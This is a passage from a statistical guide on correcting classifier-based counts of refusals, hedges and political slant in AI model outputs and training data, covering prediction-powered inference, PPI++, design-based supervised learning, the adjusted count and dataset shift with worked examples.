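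Schumacher and colleagues summarise several rules Forman proposed for picking a threshold. "Max" picks the threshold with the highest J, which would be the low one here. "X" picks the point where the false positive rate equals the share of cases missed. "T50" picks the point where sensitivity is about 50%, which is the best of the three thresholds in this example. If the auditor uses the same labels to choose the threshold and to measure the error rates, Max also tends to pick a threshold whose estimated J is high by chance.

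Median sweep, another of Forman's methods, avoids relying on one threshold. It calculates an adjusted count at every threshold where J is above 1/4 and reports the median. If five thresholds gave 3.9%, 4.6%, 5.2%, 5.5% and 9.8%, the result would be 5.2%, and the 9.8% would affect it no more than any other value above the median. In the comparison by Schumacher and colleagues, median sweep was among the best methods for two classes, though no method was best in every case.

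The cutoff of 1/4 is a rule of thumb. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a cutoff calculated to minimise the variance. The method fits a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to the scores of each class, then averages the adjusted count over the whole range of acceptable thresholds instead of taking a median. These changes make it possible to derive the method's bias and variance mathematically, which nobody had done for median sweep. In three simulation studies, continuous sweep generally beat median sweep, but the methods performed about equally well on data from a 2022 quantification competition.

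The proof that continuous sweep is unbiased assumes that the score distributions are known, but an auditor has to estimate them from labelled examples. Sweeping across thresholds reuses the same examples. If the 106 non-refusals in a validation sample are unusually easy to classify, the false positive rate will look too low at most thresholds. The estimates at those thresholds will then err in the same direction, and so will their median or average.

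## Combining a random labelled sample with the detector's output

An auditor can calculate the adjusted count using error rates measured on an older or deliberately balanced collection. If people label a random sample of the dataset itself, those labels alone give an unbiased estimate of the true rate, and the detector is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. How much it helps depends on the detector, the true rate and the method used to combine the labels with the detector's output.

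### The difference estimator

Suppose people label 200 random responses from the running example. The phrase list flagged 6.4% of all 100,000 responses. By chance, the sample might look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Other responses | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| All responses | 15 | 185 | 200 |

The human labels alone give a refusal rate of 12/200, or 6.0%. But the list flagged 7.5% of the sample and only 6.4% of the dataset, so the sample probably contains slightly too many refusals.

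Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which a group led by Anastasios Angelopoulos introduced in 2023, starts from the flagged share of the dataset and subtracts the detector's average error in the sample. Here the list flagged 15 responses and people found 12 refusals, so it overstated the rate by 1.5 points. The estimate is 6.4% − 1.5%, or 4.9%. In general,

PPI estimate = flagged share of dataset − (flagged share of sample − true-case share of sample)

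Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator", as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*. The estimator is unbiased however bad the detector is. On average, a random sample has the same flagged share and refusal rate as the dataset, so the subtraction removes the detector's net error. The auditor doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or to assume that they are the same for every kind of text.

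The subtraction also adds noise, because the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PPI is less precise than the human labels alone when the variance of the flags is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. For yes-or-no labels, this means PPI helps only if the share of refusals is more than 50 percentage points higher among flagged responses than among unflagged ones. In the running example, refusals make up 44% of the responses the phrase list flags and 2% of the rest, so PPI makes the estimate less precise. For GPT-4o, the shares are 71% and 1%, so PPI helps.

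### Tuning the weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this problem in *PPI++* by giving the detector an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = true-case share of sample + λ × (flagged share of dataset − flagged share of sample)

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the detector. For a dataset much larger than the sample, the variance is smallest when

λ = covariance of flags and human labels / variance of flags

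In the sample, 3.5% of responses are both flagged and refusals. If flags and refusals were unrelated, that share would be 6% × 7.5%, or 0.45%, so the covariance is 0.035 − 0.0045, or 0.0305. Dividing this by the variance of the flags, 0.075 × 0.925 or 0.0694, gives a λ of 0.44. The flagged share of the dataset is 1.1 points lower than that of the sample, so PPI++ lowers the human estimate by 0.44 × 1.1 points, from 6.0% to 5.5%.

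Angelopoulos and colleagues compared PPI and PPI++ on satellite data about deforestation in 1,596 regions of the Amazon. When most regions had labels, PPI gave wider intervals than the labels alone, while PPI++ gave narrower ones than either. They also estimated what fraction of 1.36 million galaxies are spirals. The galaxy classifier was so accurate that tuning made almost no difference, and both methods gave much narrower intervals than the labels alone.

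### Averaging within flagged and unflagged responses

Another method uses the labelled sample to find how common refusals are in each of the detector's two groups. In the sample, 7 of the 15 flagged responses are refusals (46.7%), as are 5 of the 185 unflagged ones (2.7%). In the whole dataset, 6.4% of responses are flagged and 93.6% are not, so the estimate is

0.064 × 46.7% + 0.936 × 2.7% = 5.5%

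This matches the PPI++ result because λ equals the difference between the refusal rates in the flagged and unflagged groups (46.7% − 2.7% = 44 percentage points, or 0.44). If the flagged share of the dataset rose by one point, one response in a hundred would move from the unflagged group to the flagged group, and the estimate would rise by 0.44 points. With only two groups, a single weight can account for all the information the flags provide about the true rate.

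Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this method from statistical efficiency theory. They prove that, in large samples, no other regular estimator that uses the same data has a smaller variance. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent to this method for yes-or-no labels, but the two can differ when a judge gives ratings. For example, if refusals are rare at ratings 1 and 2 but very common at 3, no single weight fits all three ratings, and a separate average for each rating is more precise.

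For yes-or-no labels, averaging within groups is also easier to explain than PPI++, and its result always lies between 0% and 100%. PPI can give a negative rate if the sample happens to contain many false alarms.

### Why the adjusted count is less precise

The auditor could also use the 200 labels to estimate the phrase list's error rates and compute the adjusted count. In this sample, sensitivity is 7/12 and the false positive rate is 8/188, so J is 0.54 and the adjusted count is 4.0%. This calculation is algebraically equivalent to the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J, or 1.85. The 1.1-point gap between the sample and the dataset shifts the adjusted count about four times as much as it shifts the PPI++ estimate.

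Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random labelled sample, PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the adjusted count for every imperfect detector that is better than chance. This is because the variance is a U-shaped function of the weight λ, with its lowest point at the PPI++ weight. The PPI++ weight is a difference between two shares, so it cannot exceed 1, while the adjusted count's weight, 1/J, is greater than 1 for any such detector. PPI's weight of 1 is therefore closer to the best weight than 1/J is.

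The next table applies the variance formulas to the running example, with 200 random labels and a true rate of 5%. It gives 95% margins in percentage points.

| | Phrase list | Fine-tuned judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 | ±3.0 | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ or averaging within groups | ±2.7 | ±2.7 | ±1.9 |
| PPI | ±3.3 | ±4.5 | ±2.1 |
| Adjusted count | ±5.7 | ±5.6 | ±2.4 |

Using the phrase list to compute the adjusted count gives a margin of error almost twice as large as ignoring the list. For the fine-tuned judge, all four methods are still far better than the raw count, which is off by more than eleven points. This ranking depends on people labelling a random sample of the same dataset, and it can change when the labels come from elsewhere.

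Chen and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The judges' sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. The corrected intervals generally contained the true rate about as often as they should, but PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. These judges were poor, with a J between 0.2 and 0.6, so the gap would be smaller for a good refusal detector.

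Their test on real data used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 human votes. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, computed 90% intervals, and repeated this 1,000 times.

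| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, averaging within groups, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Adjusted count | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about a win rate, but the best methods also did poorly. Each estimate used only 41 to 49 human votes, and the standard formula gives an interval of about 23 to 26 points for that many votes without a judge. The judges probably added nothing because they agreed so poorly with users. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and both judges had a J of only 0.14 in the comparison with Qwen3-235B.

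### How many labels a detector is worth

With the best weight and a large dataset, the variance of the estimate is

variance = θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / m

Here m is the number of labelled items and ρ is the correlation between the detector's flags and the human labels. The variance for human labels alone is θ(1 − θ)/m, so the detector is worth multiplying the number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). The correlation depends on the true rate as well as on the detector:

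ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / (p(1 − p))

| | 200 labels are worth, at a true rate of 5% | 200 labels are worth, at a true rate of 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 256 | 302 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 258 | 559 |
| GPT-4o | 525 | 900 |

When the true rate is 47%, adding the fine-tuned judge's output improves the estimate as much as nearly tripling the number of labels. At 5%, the gain is equivalent to less than a third more labels, about the same as with the phrase list, because most of the responses the judge flags are false alarms. An auditor who already has the phrase list may as well use it, but labelling another 60 responses would help as much. GPT-4o saves more than 300 labels at 5%, which could easily justify the cost of running it.

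The adjusted count is more precise than the human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, and of the three detectors only GPT-4o meets this condition at a true rate of 5%. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition is the same as the one Lee and colleagues derived. If both are below about 85%, the adjusted count is less precise than the human labels at every true rate. PPI++ has no such cutoff in large samples, because any correlation reduces its variance.

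### When the labelled sample is small

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but their proof is for the limit as the number of labels grows. Mani and colleagues analysed the case where the auditor has few labels and must also use them to estimate λ, the weight given to the detector's output. If λ is badly wrong, using the detector adds more noise to the estimate than it removes.

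For normally distributed data, PPI++ gives a more accurate estimate than the human labels alone only if the correlation between the detector's output and the human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, and the phrase list's correlation of 0.47 is well above it. Rare yes-or-no labels are harder, because λ, the weight PPI++ gives the detector's output, is then estimated from only a handful of refusals.

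Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance formula for a version of PPI++ that splits the labels in two, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. For the phrase list at a true rate of 5%, the formula gives a margin of ±2.8 points with 200 labels, slightly worse than the ideal ±2.7. With about 100 labels, the list barely improves the estimate. With 50 labels, the list widens the margin from ±6.0 points to ±6.6, and even GPT-4o makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 50 contains only two or three refusals on average, too few to estimate how well any detector finds them.

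Splitting the labels also avoids misleadingly narrow intervals. If the auditor estimates λ and the margin of error from the same labels, the usual variance formula always gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone would, even when the estimate is less precise. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the split version or from the labels alone. For a small sample of a rare behaviour, it is safer to report the estimate from the human labels alone, with a Wilson interval.

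### Design-based supervised learning

PPI in its basic form needs a simple random sample, but an auditor may have chosen to label more of the flagged responses. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) handle this case in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), gives every text a corrected value. For a text that people have labelled, it is

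corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / selection probability

For any other text, the corrected value is just the prediction. The estimated rate is the average over the whole dataset.

In the earlier sample, people labelled 2% of the 14,000 flagged responses and 0.4% of the 86,000 others. The prediction is 1 for a flagged response and 0 for an unflagged one, so the predictions add up to 14,000. People found 190 false alarms among the flagged responses they read, and each lowers the total by 1/0.02, or 50. They also found two refusals among the unflagged responses they read, and each raises the total by 1/0.004, or 250. The corrected total is 14,000 − 9,500 + 500 = 5,000, which gives the true rate of 5%. The corrected value for a single response, such as 1 − 50 = −49 for a false alarm, is meaningful only as part of the average.

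With a simple random sample, DSL is the same as PPI if it uses the flags as predictions. But Egami and colleagues usually replace the flags with predictions from a model trained on the human labels. This model can also use features such as a text's length or source. To avoid overfitting, they divide the texts into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples, as long as every text had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling.

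The tests of DSL covered tasks such as finding misinformation, each with about 500 texts and 100 human labels. On the misinformation task, the language model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly. Its raw count was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval around that count contained the true rate in only 0.6% of trials, compared with 96.2% for the DSL interval. The typical error was 4.3 points for DSL and 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the language model was right only 56.6% of the time, the errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so DSL hardly improved on the human labels alone. The language model dates from 2023, and with a better one, DSL would need fewer human labels.

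*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI on four datasets and found DSL more accurate on average. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The researchers were estimating five regression coefficients at once, and a single rate should need fewer labels.

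All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends DSL to cases where annotators make mistakes and an adjudicator reviews only some of their labels. It applies the same correction twice, first using the adjudicated labels to correct the annotators' labels, then using the result to correct the detector's output.

### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

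Researchers often skip these corrections, and the errors then affect comparisons between groups of texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

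The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest ones for about half. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed. Even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions, as some with an F-measure of 93% did half the time on one task. Choosing among the models and prompts could produce a false significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

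These figures probably overstate the risk for a refusal audit today, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and tasks such as classifying ideology are harder than recognising a plain refusal. Also, when a result based on the human labels is close to the usual 5% significance threshold, changing a few labels can reverse the conclusion. But results far from the threshold were often wrong too.

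Baumann and colleagues then tested ways to reduce the errors. Without a correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out significant. Using only 100 human labels cut this to about 10%. DSL and a related method also reduced false positives, but the share of real differences they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the uncorrected intervals were too narrow. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

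That result seems to conflict with the finding by Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues that corrected estimates were usually closer to the truth than estimates from expert labels alone. However, the two studies used different datasets, and the first counted conclusions about statistical significance, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the correct coefficient. Neither study tested PPI++ on a single rate, the case where the theory is clearest.

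An auditor comparing the refusal rates of two models faces the same trade-off. Suppose both models refuse 5% of the time, but the phrase list's false positive rate is half a point higher for one of them. With 100,000 responses from each, the difference in flagged shares would usually be highly significant, even though the refusal rates are equal. With 200 random labels from each dataset, PPI++ would rarely produce such a false difference, but its margin of error for the difference would be about ±3.8 points, so it would usually fail to detect a real gap of two points.

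## When error rates differ between datasets

A detector's measured error rates apply to a new dataset only if the two datasets differ in certain limited ways. An auditor who overlooks this can report a difference between two datasets where hedges are equally common, and correcting the counts with those rates can even make the false difference larger.

### Three kinds of shift

Under prior shift, the true rate changes but the mix of texts within each class stays the same. Suppose a developer deletes half of the 5,000 refusals in the running example at random. The true rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. The remaining refusals are worded like the deleted ones, so the phrase list still finds 56% of them, and it still wrongly flags 3.8% of the other responses. Its precision falls from 44% to 28% because it flags half as many refusals as before but just as many other responses.

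Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, but people would still label any given text the same way. For example, one dataset may contain mostly medical answers and another mostly programming answers. Hedges are probably more common in the medical answers and worded differently. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of text, so they can change when the mix does.

Under concept shift, the same text gets a different label. Suppose annotators treated partial refusals as compliance in an old validation sample, but annotators in a new audit count them as refusals. If 2,000 of the 100,000 responses are partial refusals, the true rate rises from 5% to 7% although no response has changed. A correction based on the old labels would still give 5%.

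Datasets often differ in several of these ways at once. González and colleagues point out that no general method reliably identifies which kind of shift is present.

### What each method needs to stay the same

Every correction takes some quantity from the validation sample and applies it to the dataset, so that quantity has to be the same in both. Lee and colleagues list which quantity must match for each method and test the methods in a simulation. The simulated judge has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true rate is 50% in the dataset and varies from 25% to 75% in the validation sample.

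The judge flags 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of the dataset. At a validation rate of 25%, it flags 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 45% of the validation sample. Half of the flagged items in the sample are true cases, as are 4.5% of the unflagged ones.

| Method | What has to be the same in the sample and the dataset | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Nothing, but false positives and misses have to cancel in the dataset | 60% | 60% |
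| Human labels alone | True rate | 25% | 25% |
| PPI | Average error (flagged share minus true rate) | 60% − (45% − 25%) | 40% |
| Averaging within groups | Share of true cases among flagged and among unflagged items | 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 4.5% | 32% |
| Adjusted count | Sensitivity and specificity | (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) | 50% |

PPI subtracts too much because the judge overstates the rate by 20 points in the validation sample but by only 10 points in the dataset. The sample has a larger share of non-cases, so the judge produces proportionally more false positives there. If the validation rate is 75%, the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel in the sample, so PPI makes no correction and its estimate stays at 60%. Only the adjusted count was unbiased at every validation rate in the simulation.

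The errors can be much larger when the true rate is low. Of the 200 labelled responses about toxins, 47% are refusals, and the phrase list understates that rate by 18.5 points. If an auditor used these responses for PPI on the running example, the estimate would be 6.4% + 18.5%, or about 25%. Averaging within groups would give 33%, and the adjusted count would give the true 5%.

Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, proves a general version of this result. An estimator is Fisher consistent if it gives the right answer when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. The adjusted count is Fisher consistent under prior shift but may not be under other kinds of shift. Tasche also notes that inferring the true rate in a new dataset from old labels requires assuming that the two datasets have something in common.

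### When the adjusted count fails too

The simulation keeps the judge's error rates fixed, so it tests only prior shift. If the judge's specificity on the dataset were 60% instead of 70%, it would flag 65% of the items, and the adjusted count would be 58% instead of 50%. In general, if the error rates change between the validation sample and the dataset,

error in the adjusted count = [(1 − θ) × change in false positive rate + θ × change in sensitivity] / J

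Here J comes from the validation sample. When the true rate is 5%, a change in the false positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal change in sensitivity. For GPT-4o in the running example, the estimate would rise by 1.1 points if the false positive rate were one point higher than measured, but would fall by only 0.6 points if sensitivity were ten points lower.

Lee and colleagues recommend the adjusted count, while Chen and colleagues showed that PPI++ is more precise. Their conclusions differ because they assume different sources of labels. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the dataset itself. The sample then matches the dataset on average in every respect, so all the requirements in the table hold except the raw count's, and the auditor can choose the most precise method. Lee and colleagues assume that people labelled a validation set once,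 in advance, while new data keeps arriving with different true rates. PPI++ is then biased, and the adjusted count is the better choice if the error rates are stable.

If the labels come from another dataset and the texts also differ, neither method is reliable. For example, an auditor might label a random sample in January and reuse it in June, after the model or its users have changed.

### Experiments with each kind of shift

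González and colleagues tested how much each kind of shift matters. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and in most experiments counted reviews with four or five stars as positive. They trained each classifier on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in test samples of 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of their six methods. The average score is the mean of the classifier's probabilities, and SLD is a score-based method designed for prior shift.

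| Difference between training and test reviews | Raw count | Adjusted count | Average score | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| True rate differs by 50 points | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| All electronics in training, all books in the test | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Share of books 50 points higher, true rate 75% instead of 50% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| All electronics to all books, true rate 75% instead of 50% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

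The corrections helped when only the true rate changed. The adjusted count's average error was still 8.9 points, mainly because one class made up only 2% of the reviews in some training sets, which is too few examples to estimate that class's error rate. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, J was below 0.05.

When only the product category changed, the adjusted count was worse than the raw count, and SLD, the best method under prior shift, was the worst of the four. SLD treats a change in the scores as a change in the true rate, but here the scores changed because people describe books and headphones differently. When the true rate changed too, the corrections still helped if the category changed partially, but all four methods in the table were off by more than 20 points if it changed completely.

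The researchers also changed the number of positive book reviews while keeping the other groups fixed. They call this local covariate shift, and it can easily happen with refusals. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 98% and catches 90% of refusals on safety grounds but only 50% of refusals for lack of ability. The validation sample has equal numbers of each, so the measured sensitivity is 70%. In the new dataset, 5.5% of responses are safety refusals and 2.5% are inability refusals, so the true rate is 8%. The detector flags 8.0% of the responses, which is correct by chance. The adjusted estimate is 8.9%, because the correction adds back more missed refusals than there are. In the reviews experiment, errors in the raw count also happened to cancel, and the correction could make the estimate worse.

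To simulate concept shift, González and colleagues changed the number of stars a review needed to count as positive. In one case, a review needed at least two stars in the training data but five in the test data. Each rating was equally common, so even a classifier that had learned the old definition perfectly would label 80% of the test reviews positive, when only 20% were positive under the new definition. Every method got worse as the difference between the definitions grew.

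These classifiers relied on word counts. A current language model would probably transfer much better from electronics to books, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to how large a modern judge's errors would be. But the same corrections would fail for the same reasons if a judge's error rates differed between datasets.

### An audit of political content in training data

Ceron and colleagues measured political slant in six datasets used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They drew random samples, removed non-English documents and left out the code and mathematics subsets. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When only one model labelled a document as slanted, the researchers used that label, and when the two models gave opposite slants, they used Gemma's. "Neutral" covered both balanced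 political texts and texts unrelated to politics.

| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left/right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pre-training) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, later pre-training) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
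| OLMo 3 preference training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These are raw counts. To test the classifier, the researchers ran it on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and wrongly flagged 14% of the neutral ones.

That last error rate cannot apply to the fine-tuning data. If the classifier wrongly flagged 14% of neutral documents there, it would flag about 14% of the sample even if no document had a slant. It flagged only 2.6%, so adjusting the count with the error rate from the news articles would give a negative number.

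The likely reason is that neutral documents in the two collections are mostly about different subjects. Neutral news articles are often about politics. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral training documents by topic, the largest groups included casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic, and only about 2% of the documents fell into a group on government and elections. A classifier is much less likely to wrongly find a political slant in a Python exercise than in a report on Congress.

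The false positive rate on the fine-tuning sample is therefore at most 2.6%, but anything from none to all of the flags could be false. A second validation set, drawn from Dolma, might have narrowed this range, but it contains only left-leaning documents (81) and right-leaning ones (64). The researchers left out neutral documents because a document that takes no side on their eight policies might still have a political slant. The appendices contain no false positive rate for training documents either. The topic analysis covers only documents that the classifier did not flag, so it can reveal missed cases but not false positives.

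### How fragile the 6.28 ratio is

The classifier labelled 3,289 fine-tuning documents as left-leaning and 523 as right-leaning. The next table shows how many of each would remain after subtracting false alarms, for several assumed false-alarm rates.

| Neutral documents wrongly labelled left | Neutral documents wrongly labelled right | Left remaining | Right remaining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
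| 0% | 0% | 3,289 | 523 | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3,148 | 382 | 8.2 |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 2,863 | 97 | 29 |
| 1% | 0% | 1,864 | 523 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 0% | 409 | 523 | 0.8 |

If the classifier labels equally many documents wrongly left and wrongly right, the true ratio is higher than 6.28, because the errors make up a larger share of the smaller group. To reverse the imbalance, it would have to wrongly label about 1.9% of neutral documents left and none right. That seems unlikely, because the published precision figures for the news articles imply roughly 140 wrong "left" labels and 120 wrong "right" ones, so the classifier did not strongly favour either side there.

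The classifier can also confuse left with right. The results on the Dolma documents imply that it labelled about 10 of the 81 left-leaning documents as right-leaning. If it did the same in the fine-tuning data, about 500 of the 523 documents labelled "right" would actually be left-leaning, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be well over 100. But with only 81 documents, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%. At 7% the ratio would be about 15, and above 13% the corrected number of right-leaning documents would be negative. In Dolma 3, an error rate of 10 in 81 would raise the ratio only from 1.8 to about 2.6, because right-leaning documents are much more common there.

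Ceron and colleagues report a 95% interval of 5.75 to 6.90 for the fine-tuning ratio. The interval accounts for the random sampling of documents but not for classification errors, which could change the ratio far more. Readers can reasonably conclude that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in this dataset, but not that the ratio is about six.

As a separate check, the researchers counted documents from news outlets whose leaning they already knew. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents in three pre-training datasets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) were left-leaning, so this adds little evidence of an imbalance. The check also leaves out the fine-tuning data because it has no web addresses.

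People could settle much of the uncertainty by reading all 523 documents labelled right and a random 500 of those labelled left, and recording the true leaning of each. This would show how many of those labels are correct, but they would also need to read a sample of the documents labelled neutral to find left- or right-leaning ones that the classifier missed.

### The correlation with model stances

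Ceron and colleagues also compared the training documents with the opinions that the models express. They presented each model with 239 policy statements in 72 versions each and sampled 30 answers to every version. GPT-5.4-mini labelled the documents' stances on eight policies, and the researchers scored each policy as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

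Across seven model-dataset pairs, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

This result is less sensitive to labelling errors than the left/right ratio. If the errors shrink or shift the scores for all eight policies equally, the correlation stays the same. Errors that differ between policies could change it, and the labeller's precision did vary, from 69% on law and order to 86% on migration.

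However, a high correlation is easy to get here. Supporting four of the policies counts as left-leaning and supporting the other four as right-leaning, so any left-leaning model or dataset will tend to score high on the first four and low on the rest. The four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions should match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The 0.88 correlation shows that models and datasets lean the same way, but it is weak evidence that a particular dataset shaped a particular model. The researchers describe the link as an association, not a causal effect.

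### False differences between datasets

Unequal error rates are most misleading when an auditor compares datasets. Suppose two models both hedge in 20% of their responses. A word list for detecting hedges has 95% specificity on both, but its sensitivity is 90% on the first model, which writes "perhaps" and "might", and 60% on the second, which more often uses phrases such as "I wouldn't bet on it".

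- **First model:** 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% flagged
- **Second model:** 0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 16% flagged

These error rates can also hide a real difference. If the second model hedged in 31% of its responses, the list would flag 22% of all its responses, the same share as for the first model.

Correcting both counts with one pooled set of error rates widens the false difference. If the validation sample contains equal numbers of hedges from each model, the pooled sensitivity is 75% and J is 0.70. The adjusted counts are then (22% − 5%)/0.70 = 24.3% and (16% − 5%)/0.70 = 15.7%, so the difference grows from 6 points to 8.6. With separate error rates, both adjusted counts are 20%.

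### Refusals in models retrained for warmth

Retraining a model to write differently can change the error rates of a phrase list used to classify its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. They also trained two of the models on a cold version. Before measuring accuracy on most of their question sets, they removed refusals, which they found by searching for phrases such as "i cannot", "i am unable" and "as an ai".

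| Matches among 14,000 responses | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, medical questions | 633 (4.5%) | 50 (0.4%) | 710 (5.1%) |
| Llama-8B, medical questions | 708 (5.1%) | 56 (0.4%) | – |
| Mistral Small, medical questions | 60 (0.4%) | 91 (0.7%) | – |
| Mistral Small, trivia | 14 (0.1%) | 147 (1.1%) | – |

These figures may overstate how much warmth training reduced the Llama models' refusals of medical questions, because the training also changed how refusals are worded. The drop would be more than nine in ten if the figures were treated as refusal rates. Ibrahim and colleagues drew equally from six types of conversation, including refusals, and told GPT-4o to use contractions in the warm versions. The phrase list includes "i am unable" and "i do not have" but not "I'm unable" or "I don't have", so it may miss many warm refusals.

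The number of false alarms may have changed as well. A reply such as "I cannot examine your brother, but this sounds like asthma" matches the list even though it answers the question. If the original Llama models often added such disclaimers, part of the drop could come from fewer disclaimers rather than fewer refusals.

Changes in wording probably do not explain all of the change in match counts. If Llama-70B's refusal rate had stayed the same and there were no false alarms, the list's sensitivity for that model would have had to fall by 92%. Mistral Small's matches rose after warmth training, which is hard to explain if the list simply misses warm refusals. The counts alone are not enough to determine how much each model's refusal rate changed, or even whether it rose or fell.

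The researchers used a better method for harmful requests. A language-model judge found similar refusal rates in warm and original models, and it agreed with each of two human raters on 91.9% of 235 responses. Those responses came from both warm and original models, so the researchers could also have checked whether the judge's error rates differed between them, but the paper reports agreement only for the two combined. The result is also weak evidence about medical questions, which models refuse for different reasons.

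### Checks and repairs

The safest approach is to label a random sample from every dataset being compared and correct each dataset's count using its own labels. Annotators should see the items in mixed order, without knowing which dataset each came from, so that they apply the same standard to all of them.

If the auditor knows which feature of the texts affects the detector's error rates, grouping the texts by that feature and correcting each group separately can make old labels usable. Lee and colleagues suggest this for features such as length. Suppose a detector catches 90% of refusals but wrongly flags 1% of short non-refusals and 10% of long ones. Half the responses in the validation sample are long, compared with 80% in the new dataset. The true refusal rate is 5% for both short and long responses in both datasets.

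| | Flagged share | False positive rate used | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses, one correction | 12.3% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Short responses | 5.45% | 1% | 5.0% |
| Long responses | 14% | 10% | 5.0% |

The auditor then weights the group estimates by the size of each group in the new dataset, which here gives 5%. This method requires enough labelled non-refusals in each group. It also fails if error rates change within the groups, for example because the long responses in the new dataset are about a different subject.

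Separating types of refusal can help in a similar way. González and colleagues note that local covariate shift becomes ordinary prior shift if the subclasses are observable. In the earlier example, an auditor could treat safety refusals, inability refusals and other responses as three classes and use one confusion matrix to correct their estimated rates together. The detector would have to label the two types of refusal separately.

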